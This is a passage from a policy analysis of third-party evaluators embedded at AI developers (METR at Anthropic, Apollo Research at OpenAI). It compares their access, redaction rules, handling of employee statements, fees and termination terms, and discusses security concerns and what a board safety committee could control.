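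OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs, which is less access than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agreed that it did not meet the pledge, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to give them access.

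The terms for Apollo can be compared with those METR had in its pilot and at Anthropic:

| | METR's pilot | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The most capable internal models and information on how companies used and monitored AI | Access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and staff, for four questions |
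| Redaction | Each company could remove its own non-public information | Anthropic could remove non-public information and most of the key evidence went | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Unfavourable findings | No right to approve the industry report | No veto | OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
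| Employee statements | Company approval needed for anything non-public | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Publishable only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish the facts independently |
| Payment | None; free tokens | None; free tokens | Apollo generally asks for market value |
| How it can end | A company could leave silently | Anthropic can revoke access, as Gyges points out | The pilot lasts four months |

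Payment explains few of the differences in the table. METR had broader access at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI, but Apollo has clearer protection against redactions that only spare the company embarrassment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has the same protocols for scope, disputes, employee statements, cooling-off periods and publication whether or not an evaluator accepts a fee. METR, which is unpaid, and Apollo, which is normally paid, will therefore work at OpenAI under the same rules. Their reports may offer the first rough comparison of paid and unpaid evaluators, though the two are studying different questions.

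The rule on employee statements could be the most restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues ignored a warning about a model. Apollo can publish this if it finds the warning and the replies in OpenAI's records. If the conversation was spoken and left no record, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm it formally. OpenAI can decline, and Apollo may then tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

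There is a fair reason for the rule. One employee can misremember or know only part of the story, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they know something the records leave out, and the rule gives the company the most control over that information. OpenAI has some incentive to confirm what is true, because a refusal would look bad, but if it did refuse, readers still wouldn't learn what the engineer said.

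### Secrets, security and accuracy

Developers have good reasons to want some control. Anthropic said in its October announcement that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. It said its redactions in METR's November report removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is partly a safety argument, because anyone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly should hesitate to publish how the fastest company develops it.

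The argument justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the evidence from a parliamentary committee or regulator that can receive it in confidence. Evaluators don't generally ask to publish everything. METR accepted redactions and asked for the right to tell readers about them, and Apollo calls its own version of this right essential to its pilot.

Security is also a serious concern. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May somebody tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's network that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A developer could reasonably worry about giving unreleased models to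 a non-profit of about 35 people.

To reduce the risk of leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers testing an unreleased model know which developer made it, and they refer to the model by a codename. This should reassure developers, but it also weakens independence, because fewer of METR's own staff can notice if a colleague has softened a report.

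Working on the developer's premises solves much of the security problem without giving the developer any say over the conclusions. The measures that Reuters described would be more intrusive. An engineer will probably speak less freely to an evaluator if someone from the company is watching. A ban on working at two developers at once would also tie up scarce evaluators, because the field is so small. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the ban would have to apply to individual researchers. Having six people at Anthropic would already make about a sixth of METR's staff unavailable to all other developers.

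Accuracy is the easiest concern to meet, since a company can correct a draft without having the power to approve it. In the pilot, METR gave companies a week's notice and made minor edits in response to their comments. After its critical review in May, METR updated the review to reflect the changes Anthropic planned to make to its report, then published both versions and explained how they differed.

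OpenAI's request for time to fix problems makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that a model is too dangerous to release. Developers release models so often that a 60-day wait could delay the public warning until after the launch. An agreement could allow a delay in publishing the details of a flaw but not the overall conclusion, and let the evaluator warn an overseer immediately.

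### How much of the pressure comes from the fee

METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or a little over half a person-year. At AVERI's rate, METR might have charged about $250,000 for that labour. If *r*, the chance of losing the developer over a plain report, is 0.5, refusing the fee lowers the expected cost of such a report by at most $125,000.

The access is probably worth far more. If it is worth $3 million to METR, which is only a guess, a plain report still has an expected cost of $1.5 million, more than the $1 million cost of silence in the earlier example. A fee of this size would matter more than access only if the access were worth very little to METR.

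Accenture is different because it doesn't need access to frontier models to attract staff or clients. The money from its partnership with Anthropic and their joint business selling Claude is probably worth far more to it than the access. Control over access therefore seems to matter more for a small specialist such as METR, while money matters more for a consultancy that sells other services. Apollo probably depends on both, because it has few possible customers and needs their permission to study models from the inside.

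### What a safety committee could take over

A board safety committee that only set and paid the fee would change nothing for METR, which doesn't charge one. It would help Apollo a little, because management could no longer withhold its payment, but management could still keep Apollo out of the next training run. Accenture would still have to worry about the joint business. A pooled fund would have the same limits if it paid evaluators but let each developer decide what the evaluators could see.

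The committee could do more by taking over the other powers in the agreement:

1. It could let the evaluator extend the scope. If METR found something worrying in the training run that OpenAI had chosen, it could ask the committee for access to another one.
2. It could decide whether a passage is confidential, instead of only asking management why it was removed. OpenAI's protocols already cover disputes, and they would protect assessors better if the final decision belonged to Zico Kolter's committee and not to an executive.
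3. It could require management to confirm or deny an employee's statement within a fixed time. If management refused, the directors could interview the employee themselves.
4. It could promise to announce any early end to the engagement, which would rule out a silent exit.

Management would keep some powers whatever the contract said. Engineers have to find the documents and explain the systems, and they can do so slowly. The committee could ask the evaluator to log every request and how long the answer took, which would at least show any pattern of delay.

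Directors may also favor secrecy because they want to protect the company's lead over its competitors and may not want the public to know about a problem they failed to prevent. Letting a committee of directors decide what to redact would mean that at least one group independent of management had seen all the evidence, but it would not have given Byrne's committee the information it wanted. An outside overseer needs its own legal right to the report, like the one the federal bill would give the Under Secretary of Commerce.

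By December 15, 2026, Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their access and independence as well as their funding.
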